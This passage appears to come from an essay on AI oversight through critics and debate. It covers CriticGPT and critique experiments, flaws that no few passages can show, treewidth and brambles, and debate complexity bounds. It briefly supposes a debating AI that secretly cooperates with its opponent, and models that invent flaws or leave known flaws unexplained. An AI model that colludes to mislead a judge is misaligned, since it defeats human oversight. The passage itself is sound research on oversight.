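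The number of requirements a critic has to quote depends on what kind of choices they restrict. These are the results that Amenta and colleagues survey, with ten quantities as an example:

| What the requirements restrict | Most requirements a critic needs, for d quantities | For ten quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Each quantity separately, to an unbroken range | 2 | 2 |
| The quantities jointly, to a convex set | d + 1 | 11 |
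| The same, but every quantity must be a whole number | 2^d | 1,024 |

The results with small numbers apply to many ordinary problems in plans, such as deadlines, budgets and weight limits. The result for whole numbers is much less useful to a critic. A plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions has 20 quantities that must each be 0 or 1, and the theorem guarantees only that about a million requirements are enough, which is more than most plans contain. Even a list of the right requirements might not convince the judge, who would still have to confirm that they contradict each other. Basu and colleagues point out that when some quantities must be whole numbers, no known method can confirm this in time polynomial in the theorem's limit on the list's length.

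The result also depends on the ranges having no gaps. Suppose a murder mystery has 64 suspects, and each of its 64 chapters gives a different suspect a perfect alibi. By the end, nobody could have committed the murder, which is a definite flaw. But any 63 chapters leave one suspect without an alibi, so the critic has to show the judge the entire book. Helly's theorem doesn't apply because suspects, unlike dates, can't be ordered so that every chapter leaves an unbroken range of them.

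### Experiments with AI critics

Mathematics can show that a short witness exists, meaning a few passages that prove the flaw. Experiments are needed to test whether AI systems find such passages and whether people recognize them as proof.

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries, each about one topic in a text. The texts in the main experiment were a few pages long. The researchers asked human evaluators to write as many different criticisms as they could while reading only as much of the text as they needed. Some evaluators worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others. For a third group, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw.

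The evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. For summaries written by a model, evaluators found something to criticize in 78% of cases with help and 54% without it. The extra criticisms were mostly minor, though evaluators also found more major ones.

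Most of the model's criticisms were about things the summary had left out. Such omissions are easier to prove than the unopened letter in the novel, because the judge can read the whole summary and then the one passage it fails to cover. These results are therefore weak evidence about omissions in long works.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticizes computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

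CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code, with about four quotations per review, so its output is already a set of short witnesses. In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir", so it checks that the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and pointed out that an attacker could give another directory a similar name. A path that starts with "/safedir2", for example, would pass. Anyone who knows what the program is for can confirm the problem from the check alone.

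Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews more than 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues say this was mainly because the human reviewers made fewer comments, and secondarily because they were unfamiliar with some of the software.

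These results support the view that serious flaws can be shown in a few passages, but the experiments were biased in its favor. The people who planted flaws in the summaries and the code also had to describe them, so every planted flaw was one that somebody could point out. A human evaluator had already noticed and explained each of the natural bugs. Flaws that no one could describe in a few sentences were unlikely to get into either test, so the results don't show what share of serious flaws critics can point out. The artifacts were also small. Each was a few pages of text or one answer from ChatGPT, which is closer in length to a chapter than to a book.

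Both studies also used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current critics perform. The AI reviewer caught the memory error in Sumner's translation of Bun, a much larger artifact than either study used, but a single success in one developer's account of his own project doesn't establish how often such reviewers succeed.

### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not explain

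A critic that can tell a novel is bad but can't explain why is of little use to a judge. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticized both answers, a person judged whether the criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the answer these judgments favored. If the first method selects better answers, the model's ratings reflect information about quality that its criticisms don't convey.

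With summaries, the first method selected better answers. The difference was about the same for small and large models, with no sign of shrinking as models improved. Among the simpler tasks, criticism did worse than the model's own rating on a version of satisfiability, but better on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text.

In the satisfiability task, any wrong answer can be proved wrong by quoting one condition that the model's setting of the variables fails to meet. The model still recognized more errors than it could point out. This counts against the conclusion that unexplained flaws are the diffuse ones, since a gap of this kind may instead reflect a weak critic.

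The gap for summaries may have a different cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might rate a summary low because it recognizes the style of a writer whose summaries tend to have flaws, without having detected a flaw in this one. The model would then have a good reason for its rating but nothing in the summary to point to. They also think that problems a model can't put into words may be a core difficulty in making AI systems safe.

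### Invented flaws

Critics also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. Their method for generating reviews has a setting that controls this tradeoff. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that weren't real. Many of their edits just deleted a comment.

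People also report flaws that don't exist. In the experiment with planted flaws, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the evaluators' criticisms. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when evaluators worked alone and 71% when the model helped them. More than a quarter were therefore invalid in either case, unless the writers rejected valid criticisms because they were protective of their own work. With the model's help, evaluators made more valid criticisms, and the share of invalid ones rose only slightly.

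For a large artifact, even a critic that rarely invents flaws can make a lot of work for the judge. Suppose a critic compares all 2,016 pairs of chapters in a consistent 64-chapter novel and wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them, or about 20 pairs. Each report quotes two chapters accurately, but its explanation of why they conflict is wrong. A judge who checks each report by reading both chapters in full could read 40 chapters without finding a contradiction.

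## The view that some flaws lie in no small set of parts

A critic that quotes passages can report only the flaws that passages can show. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the post that announced CriticGPT, lists this as one of the model's limitations. The project dealt with errors that a critic can point out in one place, but real mistakes can spread across many parts of an answer.

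Researchers often ask for localized criticism. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tells raters that a critique must point out specific flaws, and that a critique of a very long position might earn a higher score by singling out one claim as unjustified. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model learns experts' standards from their comments on particular passages. Its prompt tells it to stay at the level of a sentence, a claim or a similar block, and gives "The artifact lacks specificity" as an example of a bad criterion. This is sensible because vague complaints are hard to check. But a critic that learned from such instructions would have little reason to report that a novel drags, even if it does.

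The main argument that pointing to passages has limits, though, applies even to skilled, well-trained critics. For some flaws, every small set of passages could also appear in an artifact without the flaw, so no critic can prove the flaw with only a few passages.

### A novel with a low average

Suppose an author and a critic agree to score the pace of each chapter from 0 to 10 and to say that a novel drags if its mean score is below 5. The novel has 64 chapters and each scores 4, so it drags. The judge accepts the score of any chapter the critic shows, but knows nothing about the others.

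The chapters add up to 64 × 4 = 256 points, and the book needs 64 × 5 = 320 to pass. Any chapter the judge hasn't seen might score 10. If the critic shows k chapters, the highest total the book could have is therefore

4k + 10(64 − k) = 640 − 6k.

The critic has proved the flaw once this is below 320, which requires k to be more than 53⅓. So the critic must show 54 chapters.

| Chapters shown | Highest possible total | Highest possible mean |
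|---|---|---|
| 2 | 628 | 9.81 |
| 10 | 580 | 9.06 |
| 32 | 448 | 7.00 |
| 53 | 322 | 5.03 |
| 54 | 316 | 4.94 |

Two chapters can prove that a character makes a telephone call after his death, but here two chapters prove only that the mean score is no higher than 9.81. Choosing different chapters doesn't help, because they all score the same. If the book had 640 chapters, the critic would have to show 534 of them, which is still about five-sixths, so the flaw is diffuse. The defender of a good book has the same problem. If every chapter scores 6, the defender has to show 54 to prove that the mean is at least 5, because the unseen chapters might score 0.

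The worse the book, the fewer chapters the critic needs to prove that its average is below 5, but the critic always needs at least 33. Even if every chapter scored 0, showing 32 of them wouldn't be enough, because the other 32 could all score 10, which would make the mean exactly 5. One chapter can't prove a bad average the way one very slow response can, because no chapter scores less than 0. If every chapter scored 4.9, the critic would need 63.

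The worry about unseen chapters is reasonable when a critic chooses which chapters the judge reads. The critic will choose the slowest ones available, so ten chapters that score 4 may be weak evidence about the other 54. Without that selection, the judge would have no reason to think the rest are brilliant.

Random chapters are better evidence, as with other widespread flaws. At most 53 chapters of a book that passes can score 4 or less, so the chance that 20 random chapters all do so is at most about 1%. For a book of 640 chapters, it is at most about 2%. A judge can therefore have good grounds to believe in a flaw that has no short witness, based on a sample whose size barely depends on the length of the book. The evidence weakens as the book gets closer to the threshold, and 20 chapters that score 4.9 would be almost no evidence of whether the mean is above or below 5.

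The figure of 54 also holds only if the critic has to prove the claim by showing chapters. It would not apply to a debate where the two sides state totals and repeatedly split the disputed total in half.

### Plans that fail only as a whole

A low average is a matter of degree, but even an outright impossibility need not show up in any particular place. Graph theory provides examples. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. A plan can be represented as a graph in which each task is a point and a line joins any two tasks that can't share a time slot, perhaps because both need the same specialist. A schedule then gives each point a color, which stands for its time slot, so that no line joins two points of the same color. The fewest colors that work, called the chromatic number, is the fewest slots the plan needs.

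Suppose a plan has 63 tasks and two slots, morning and afternoon. No task can share a slot with the next one on the list, and the last can't share one with the first. The planner has to alternate between morning and afternoon, which puts the first and last tasks in the same slot, so no schedule works. But if the planner drops any one task, the other 62 fit. A critic therefore has to show all 63 tasks to prove that the plan is impossible.

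With more slots, the gap between the parts and the whole can be much wider. Erdős (1962), in *On circuits and subgraphs of chromatic graphs*, proved that for every k there is a fraction ε > 0 such that, for every large enough n, some graph with n points needs k colors although any εn of its points need at most three. So some plans need 100 slots even though every group of tasks, up to a fixed share of the whole, fits into three. If a critic objects that such a plan can't be done in 99 slots, the defender can truthfully answer that every group of tasks the critic has shown fits into three.

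Erdős doesn't construct these graphs. He shows that a random graph is likely to have both properties, as follows:

- Take n points and draw rn lines between them at random, where r is a large constant.
- In most such graphs, every set of (n/r) log r or more points contains at least one line. Points of the same color can have no lines between them, so each color covers fewer than (n/r) log r points, and the graph needs more than r/log r colors.
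- In most such graphs, it is also true that any small set of u points has fewer than 1.5u lines inside it. "Small" here means fewer than n/(10⁶r³) points.
- Any graph that needs four or more colors contains a set of points in which each has lines to at least three others in the set. If there are u points in the set, that makes at least 1.5u lines. A small set can't have so many, so it never needs four colors.

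The last two steps show that the critic's difficulty comes from the number of ways the small groups connect. Each group on its own has too few conflicts to cause trouble.

The theorem says little directly about plans of ordinary size. With r = 100, the proof gives a plan that needs at least 22 slots, but the fraction is only one trillionth. Any three tasks fit into three slots, so the result is informative only for groups of four or more, and a trillionth of a plan contains four tasks only if the plan has at least 4 trillion. Erdős remarks that he could have improved the constants, so smaller examples may well exist. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that every impossible plan contains an impossible part of some fixed size.

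Many real plans also have more structure than a random graph. Suppose 5,000 tasks have fixed hours, each needs a crane, and two tasks conflict only if their hours overlap. A planner goes through them in order of starting time and hires another crane only if all the others are busy. If the planner hires a 22nd crane, 22 tasks are under way at that moment. Those 22 tasks are enough to prove that the plan needs 22 cranes, however many other tasks it has. This resembles Helly's theorem in that unbroken ranges of time make short witnesses possible.

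### Rings

The 63 conflicting tasks form a ring. Circular timelines, like the one that took seven chapters to prove, are also rings, as are circular dependencies, in which each module imports the next and the last imports the first. Removing any one link removes the contradiction, so the critic has to show the whole ring.

A flaw that consists of a ring of parts, such as modules that import one another in a circle, falls between a contradiction between two chapters and a low average in how many parts the critic must show. A ring may have two members or 64, but the critic needs to show only the shortest one in the artifact. Even a long ring is easy to follow, because the judge checks one link at a time, and it may take little reading. If 64 modules have 1,000 lines each, the critic can show a ring that passes through all of them with one import statement from each, or 64 lines out of 64,000.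 By contrast, a judge can't assess a chapter's pace from a single line.

Whether the shortest ring gets longer as the artifact grows depends partly on how dense the links are. Erdős's argument covers graphs in which every point is linked to at least three others. If such a graph has no short ring, each step outward from any point reaches at least twice as many new points as the step before, and the graph soon runs out of points. The shortest ring therefore has at most 1 + 2 log₂ n points, which is 13 for a graph of 64 points and 19 for a graph of 640. This would help a critic show, for example, that data can travel between two modules by more than one route. The bound doesn't apply to circular imports, because the argument ignores the direction of the links, and a circular import requires them all to point the same way around the ring.

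A critic who needs a particular kind of ring may have to show a longer one. To prove that two time slots are too few, the critic needs a ring with an odd number of tasks. Erdős conjectured that every graph that needs four colors contains an odd ring whose length is at most a constant multiple of log n. He reports that Tibor Gallai constructed a counterexample.

If there are no circular imports, the defender can also show this by listing the modules so that each imports only from modules earlier in the list. The critic can refute a false list by pointing to one import that breaks the order.

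### Treewidth and tangled architecture

A measure of how thoroughly a codebase's modules interlock has to cover the whole network of modules. One candidate is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree (a branching structure with no closed loops).

To find the treewidth of a codebase, put the modules into groups, which may overlap, and connect the groups in a tree. The arrangement must follow three rules:

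- Every module belongs to at least one group.
- If two modules have a direct link, at least one group contains both.
- The groups that contain any given module form a single connected piece of the tree.

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group, minus one. The treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. For 64 modules, the treewidth is 1 if they form a tree, 2 if they form one large ring, 8 if they form an 8 × 8 grid, and 63 if every module links directly to every other.

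Low treewidth lets developers work on parts of the code separately. The modules shared by two neighboring groups in the tree separate the code on one side from the code on the other. In a codebase with a treewidth of 3, each boundary has at most four modules. If developers leave those modules unchanged, they can rework one side without looking at the other.

The defender can prove that treewidth is low by showing the groups and the tree. This proof grows with the codebase, so it isn't a short witness, but the judge doesn't have to check all of it. If it breaks a rule, the critic can point to the violation, such as a direct link between two modules that never share a group.

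Proving that treewidth is high is harder. Any m modules have a treewidth of at most m − 1, since they could all go into one group. To prove that the treewidth is at least 50, the critic must therefore show at least 51 modules. If a codebase's treewidth is a tenth of the number of its modules, the critic must show at least a tenth of the modules to prove it, so the flaw is diffuse.

The critic also has to rule out every possible arrangement into groups, and can do this with a *bramble*. *On tree width, bramble size, and expansion* (Grohe and Marx, 2008) defines a bramble as a family of connected subgraphs, any two of which touch. For a codebase, each subgraph is a connected cluster of modules, and two clusters touch if they share a module or have a direct link between them. The order of the bramble is the smallest number of modules that includes at least one from every cluster. Any arrangement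 the defender proposes must have a group that contains a module from every cluster, so a bramble of order 51 proves that the treewidth is at least 50. Seymour and Thomas proved in 1993 that every graph has a bramble that gives a lower bound equal to its treewidth.

In the 8 × 8 grid, let each cluster be a cross made up of one full row and one full column. Any two of the 64 crosses share a module, because the row of one meets the column of the other. Any set of seven modules misses at least one row and one column, so it misses the cross made up of that row and column. The eight modules on a diagonal include one from every cross. The order is therefore 8, which proves that the treewidth is at least 7, one less than its true value.

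Grohe and Marx identify two problems with using brambles as witnesses. A bramble can have an enormous number of clusters, and computing its order is NP-hard even given the full list of them. They prove that the first problem is sometimes unavoidable. For every k, they describe a graph with treewidth at least k and a number of points and lines proportional to k. In these graphs, a bramble whose order is even slightly above √k, at k^(½+ε) for some fixed positive ε, must have at least 2^(ck^ε) clusters, where c is a positive constant. But every graph of treewidth k has a bramble of manageable size whose order is at least about √k/log² k. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, a bramble of practical size may prove only that a codebase with a treewidth of 10,000 has a treewidth of at least 100.

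A small bramble can at least be easy to check. Its order can't be less than the number of clusters divided by the largest number of clusters that share a module. In the grid, each module is in 15 of the 64 crosses, and 64/15 is a little over 4, so the order is at least 5. *Constant Congestion Brambles* (Hatzel, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2020) proves that there is always a bramble of order roughly √k in which no module belongs to more than two clusters. The judge can then get a lower bound on the order by counting the clusters and dividing by two. The paper also shows that the exponential bound of Grohe and Marx is close to the best possible.

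Expanders are the graphs that cause the trouble. Each point can have as few as three lines, yet every set of points, up to a fixed share of the graph, has many neighbors outside it. In a codebase like this, every module would look clean, with only three direct links, but separating a large part of the code from the rest would require touching a great many modules. Grohe and Marx prove that any graph whose treewidth is proportional to its size contains a large part that expands in this way.

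Their result applies only to brambles, though, not to every possible proof of high treewidth. A computer can often show quickly that a graph is an expander by calculating the eigenvalues of the matrix that records its links. But the calculation uses every link, so it doesn't help a judge who can read only a few.

Tamaki (2022), in *Heuristic computation of exact treewidth*, gets small certificates by another method. Tamaki's program simplifies a graph by deleting parts of it and merging points joined by a line. These changes never raise the treewidth, so if the simplified graph has a treewidth of 12, the original's is at least 12. Tamaki tested the program on 91 graphs of 92 to 333 points from a programming competition. Within 30 minutes it found and certified the exact treewidth of 62 of them, and for another 20 the certified value was one too low. The largest certificate had 49 points,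 and a computer needed at most 0.4 seconds to check each one.

This is good evidence that high treewidth often has a compact certificate in practice, at least for graphs of a few hundred points. It is weaker evidence that a critic could show the problem to a person. Each point in the certificate can stand for many merged modules, so the links it relies on may be spread across much of the codebase, and few people could follow the final calculation by eye. The method also cannot produce a quickly checkable certificate in every case unless NP equals coNP, because deciding whether a graph's treewidth is at most a given number is NP-complete.

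A debater may also be unable to find the witness. *On Brambles, Grid-Like Minors, and Parameterized Intractability of Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2009) reports an algorithm that finds the best possible bramble for a graph of n points and treewidth k, in time that grows as n^(k+4). For a graph of 64 modules with a treewidth of 10, n^(k+4) is 64¹⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵.

### When nobody has agreed on a rule

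The calculation for the slow novel assumed that the author and critic agree that a book drags if the mean score of its chapters is below 5. Authors and critics rarely have such an agreement. Suppose instead that they agree on every chapter's score but not on how to combine the scores. Half the chapters score 2 and half score 8. If slow and fast chapters alternate, readers may enjoy the rhythm, but if the 32 slow chapters come first, many readers will give up. The mean is 5 either way. The critic wants to weight the opening more heavily, and the author the ending. The judge could read all 64 chapters and still be unable to settle whether the book drags.

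A complaint about pacing can therefore lack a short witness for two reasons. It may be an aggregate, which depends on many chapters through a rule that both sides accept, or the two sides may have no such rule. For an aggregate, the judge can read more of the book, look at a random sample, or let the debaters argue about totals. None of these helps when the sides disagree about the rule, because the chapters don't determine which rule is right. The figure of 54 chapters shows only that one exactly defined flaw is diffuse, not that slow pacing as readers ordinarily mean it is.

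The choice of rule can also determine whether a flaw is diffuse. If a publisher forbids more than three slow chapters in a row, the critic can prove a violation by showing four consecutive slow chapters. But like a cap on response times, this rule misses part of the original complaint. A 64-chapter book that repeats three slow chapters and one lively one satisfies the rule, although 48 of its chapters are slow.

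Defining tangled architecture by treewidth has a similar drawback. Suppose 63 modules all depend on one shared module and have no other links. The treewidth is 1, the lowest possible for a connected codebase, yet a careless change to the shared module could break the other 63. A developer who calls this codebase tangled may mean something other than high treewidth. Measuring real software and stories could show which rules most closely match people's complaints.

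A complaint can be well founded even if readers don't agree on a rule for when it applies. If 20 people read a novel independently and 19 of them say it drags, they are probably responding to something in the book, even if no two of them would give the same rule for what counts as dragging. A judge who hasn't read the novel could reasonably believe them, but would be relying on their testimony. A debater who wanted to prove the flaw from the text would still have to say what it consists of.

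## The view that further rounds can replace a short witness

Some plans need 100 time slots even though every group containing at most a fixed share of the tasks fits into three. A critic therefore can't prove that 99 slots are too few by showing the judge a small group of tasks. But the critic can ask the defender for a 99-slot schedule. Any such schedule puts two conflicting tasks in the same slot, and the critic needs to show the judge only those two.

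The judge has then seen one schedule fail, which doesn't prove that the others would. But the failure is evidence against them, because the defender was free to choose any schedule and had every reason to choose one that worked. The view that debate can expose diffuse flaws rests on this reasoning. Once the defender has committed to an account of the whole artifact, the critic needs a short witness only against that account, not for the original complaint.

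The same approach helps with tangled architecture. The critic can ask the defender for an arrangement in which no group has more than 50 modules, instead of proving directly that the codebase has a treewidth of at least 50. If the treewidth is 50 or more, every such arrangement breaks at least one rule. The critic might name two modules with a direct link and ask which group contains both. The defender must name a group, and the judge checks whether both modules are in it.

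### The ladder from P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues place questions on a ladder according to how many statements the debaters make before the judge decides. Here q is the question and H is the judge's quick check, and the examples are claims about a conference or a game:

| Statements | The answer is yes exactly when | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | This schedule has no clashes |
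| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Some schedule has no clashes |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Some schedule works whichever speakers arrive late |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P | Some schedule leaves a way to fill the gaps, whichever speakers cancel |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | The first player can force a win at Go, with a limit on the number of turns |

The symbol ∃ marks a statement by Alice, who argues for yes, and ∀ marks one by Bob, who argues for no. In the debate with three statements, Alice proposes a schedule, Bob names the speakers who cancel, Alice fills the gaps, and the judge checks the result. This order lets Alice adapt her repair to the cancellations, but she has to fix the schedule before she hears them. With 20 speakers there are about a million combinations of cancellations, and the judge considers only the one that Bob picks. If some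 combination would ruin Alice's schedule, Bob should pick it.

In the last case, the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question. This case corresponds to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so it can try all 2.4 quintillion orders of 20 talks by writing each one over the last. PSPACE therefore contains both NP and coNP. Most complexity theorists believe it is much larger than either, though nobody has proved that it is larger than even P.

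Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer if both debaters play as well as possible. The underlying mathematics dates from 1976. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with matching each fixed number of turns to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Chandra and Stockmeyer with the result for PSPACE.

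Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy, with a person as the judge and AI systems as the debaters, and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They are encouraged that the judge's own ability doesn't have to be the limit. In Go, two strong players can settle who wins from a given position by playing it out, and a novice who knows the rules can count the score at the end.

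### Claims and their denials

If a yes-or-no question is in PSPACE, so is its opposite, but this is not known to hold for NP. A computer that can answer a question with a polynomial amount of memory can answer the opposite question by doing the same work and reversing the result. Similarly, the denial of a quantified formula is another quantified formula, with each ∃ changed to ∀, each ∀ changed to ∃, and the final check reversed. For example, the denial of "Alice has a schedule that survives whatever Bob says" is "whatever schedule Alice proposes, Bob has an answer that ruins it".

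It still matters who speaks first when the number of statements is fixed, but not when there can be polynomially many. The debaters can then add an opening statement that the judge ignores, which lets the other side make the first real move and makes the debate only one statement longer. A critic who says that a book drags and a defender who says that it doesn't can therefore use the same kind of debate.

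### Halving a disputed total

The novel discussed earlier has 64 chapters, each scoring 4 out of 10 for pace. Its total is 256, below the 320 that the author and critic agreed it needs, but a critic who could only show chapters would have to show 54 of them to prove that the total is too low.

In the debate, Alice defends the book by claiming that the total is 320. She has to state a total for each half of the book, and the two have to add up to 320. Bob then picks one half. Alice splits its total between its own two halves, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single chapter is left. The judge reads that chapter and compares its score with the one Alice gave. The debate might go like this:

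| Chapters in dispute | Alice's total | True total | Alice's totals for the two halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 320 | 256 | 128 and 192 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 192 | 128 | 64 and 128 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 128 | 64 | 56 and 72 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 56 | 32 | 16 and 40 | 53–56 |
| 53–56 | 40 | 16 | 20 and 20 | 53–54 |
| 53–54 | 20 | 8 | 10 and 10 | 53 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to a score of 10 for chapter 53. The judge reads the chapter, finds that it scores 4, and decides for Bob.

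Bob can always find a false half to pick. Whenever Alice's total for a stretch of chapters is false, her total for at least one half is false too, because two true totals would add up to the true total for the stretch. She can tell the truth about one half, as she did about chapters 1 to 32, but then she has to fit the whole exaggeration into the other. She also can't confine it to a few chapters. No chapter can score more than 10, so she can add at most 6 of the 64 extra points to each, and she has to overstate at least 11 chapters.

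If the book really had a total of 320, Alice could give the true figures at every step, and Bob would have no false half to pick. A debate about a 640-chapter book takes at most ten halvings, and the judge still reads one chapter.

With only 64 chapters, Alice could list every score and let Bob name a false one. Halving helps when the list is too long for the judge to read. The Bun codebase, with 535,496 lines, would need 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues use the method to count the primes below some limit. If the limit is 2⁶⁴, there are about 18 quintillion numbers to consider, but after 64 halvings the judge has only one to test. The judge's only other work is addition and subtraction.

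They also mention two drawbacks. Even for a question as simple as the mean of a large set of numbers, the debate's length grows with the logarithm of the size of the set. The debaters also have to name each subset in a way the judge can understand. This is easy for chapters, which come in order, but might not be for a set of modules scattered across a codebase.

Halving also explains why debate can decide any problem in PSPACE. Suppose that the whole state of a computer fits into 64 bits. It has 2⁶⁴ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. If Alice claims that the computer eventually answers yes, she has to account for at most 2⁶⁴ steps. In each round, she states what is in memory at the midpoint of the disputed steps, and Bob says which half is wrong. After 64 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can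 check. Alice writes 64 bits per round and Bob writes one, so 4,160 bits of argument can settle a dispute over about 18 quintillion steps.

### What the judge learns from one chapter

A judge who reads chapter 53 sees that it scores 4, though Alice said 10. This proves that one of Alice's figures is false, but not that the book's total is below 320, since she could have overstated one chapter and understated another. The judge infers that her claim about the total is false because, if it were true, she could have given true figures throughout and would have had no reason to give a false one.

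If the chapter matches Alice's figure, the judge depends even more on the debaters. By itself, one match is weak evidence about the other 63 chapters. It carries weight here because Bob could have led the judge to any chapter, and would have won by choosing one that Alice had misstated. His failure to do so is good evidence for her figures only if he knows the scores and wants to win. If he is careless or secretly cooperating with Alice, the transcript may look the same.

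A short witness doesn't depend on the debaters in this way. The deathbed scene in chapter 3 and the telephone call in chapter 41 contradict each other no matter who found them or why.

A long chain of choices also gives Bob more chances to make a mistake. In the novel where two sisters pass a ring back and forth, the question is whether the number of handovers is odd or even. In each round, Alice states whether the number is odd or even for each half of a stretch of chapters, and Bob picks one of the halves. If her claim about the whole stretch is false, exactly one of her claims about the halves is false, so Bob has to pick the correct half six times in a row. If he has a 5% chance of choosing wrongly in each round, Alice's false claim survives about 26% of the time, or about 40% in a debate with ten rounds.

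### How many bits the judge must read

The judge in a halving debate reads one chapter, Bob's choices and some of Alice's totals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count all of this reading. For a yes-or-no question f about an artifact of n bits, they define the *debate query complexity*, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge needs to read, from the artifact and the debate together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read. The debaters can write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

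One method for keeping the number small is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to one step as false. The term goes back to research at OpenAI in 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe. For the novel with the ring, Alice writes down which sister has it at the end of each of the 64 chapters, and Bob names a chapter where her record goes wrong. The judge reads:

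- Bob's choice of one chapter out of 64, which takes 6 bits;
- Alice's entries for that chapter and the one before, which take 2 bits;
- whether the ring changes hands in that chapter, which takes 1 bit.

That makes 9 bits. If Alice's last entry is false, there is an earliest false entry. The entry before it is true, so the false one doesn't follow from it and the events of the chapter, and Bob can win by pointing there. If all her entries are true, each one follows from the one before, and Bob has nothing to point to. Alice has written 64 entries, and the judge reads two of them.

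Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. For example, an AND gate produces 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

Alice, who claims that the answer is no, writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice has written "yes" there. With s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to say which one. The judge reads those bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which may be bits of the artifact. If the true answer is yes and Alice has written "no" at the end, the earliest gate with a false value has true inputs, so it breaks the rule for that kind of gate. Therefore

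DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size of the circuit) + 3.

They also prove a bound of the circuit's depth plus one, where the depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the final gate. Here the debaters take turns choosing which input to follow back from each gate, until they reach a bit of the artifact. This works well when the circuit is shallow, but for a circuit with 4,096 gates and a depth of 64, it gives a bound of 65 bits, while cross-examination gives 15.

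### Why the number can't be much lower

If the answer can depend on any of the artifact's n bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. Suppose the judge reads at most 6. There is one possible place to look first, then two possible places to look next, depending on what the judge found, then four, and so on. Over all possible debates, the judge could look at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 places, so at least one of the 64 chapters in the novel with the ring would go unread in every debate. Changing that chapter could change the right answer without changing anything the judge might read, whatever the debaters said.

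Letting the judge decide at random where to look doesn't help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even a judge who has to be right only two-thirds of the time needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

An earlier result seems to do better, but it limits only how much of the debate the judge reads and lets the judge read the whole input. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that, with the right format, a judge can decide any question in PSPACE with high probability from a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. In the novel example, the judge would skip most of the argument but could read all 64 chapters, so the result is little help when the book is too long for the judge to read.

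A judge may also lack memory. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a judge whose memory and number of coin tosses stay fixed as the input grows. Such a judge can settle any question in P, with as small a chance of error as desired. One debater reports what several readers would find at different places in the input, while the judge secretly follows one of them and checks those reports. The judge still has to read through the debate, so the result reduces the memory it needs but not the reading.

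### Twenty queries for a million bits

The main theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues is an equality:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The right-hand side is the set of questions for which the number of bits the judge reads grows at most in proportion to log n. PSPACE/poly is the class PSPACE, except that the computer also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not on its contents.

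Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every question in this class needs only O(log n) bits. They start from an ordinary debate with polynomially many statements and a judge who reads all of it, then apply cross-examination to the judge's work. Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a decision, and Bob points to a false step. Because there are polynomially many steps, Bob can use O(log n) bits to identify the false one, and the judge checks only that step.

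For the other direction, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can look in only polynomially many places. The debaters can skip any round the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table that lists where the judge looks next after each possible set of findings.

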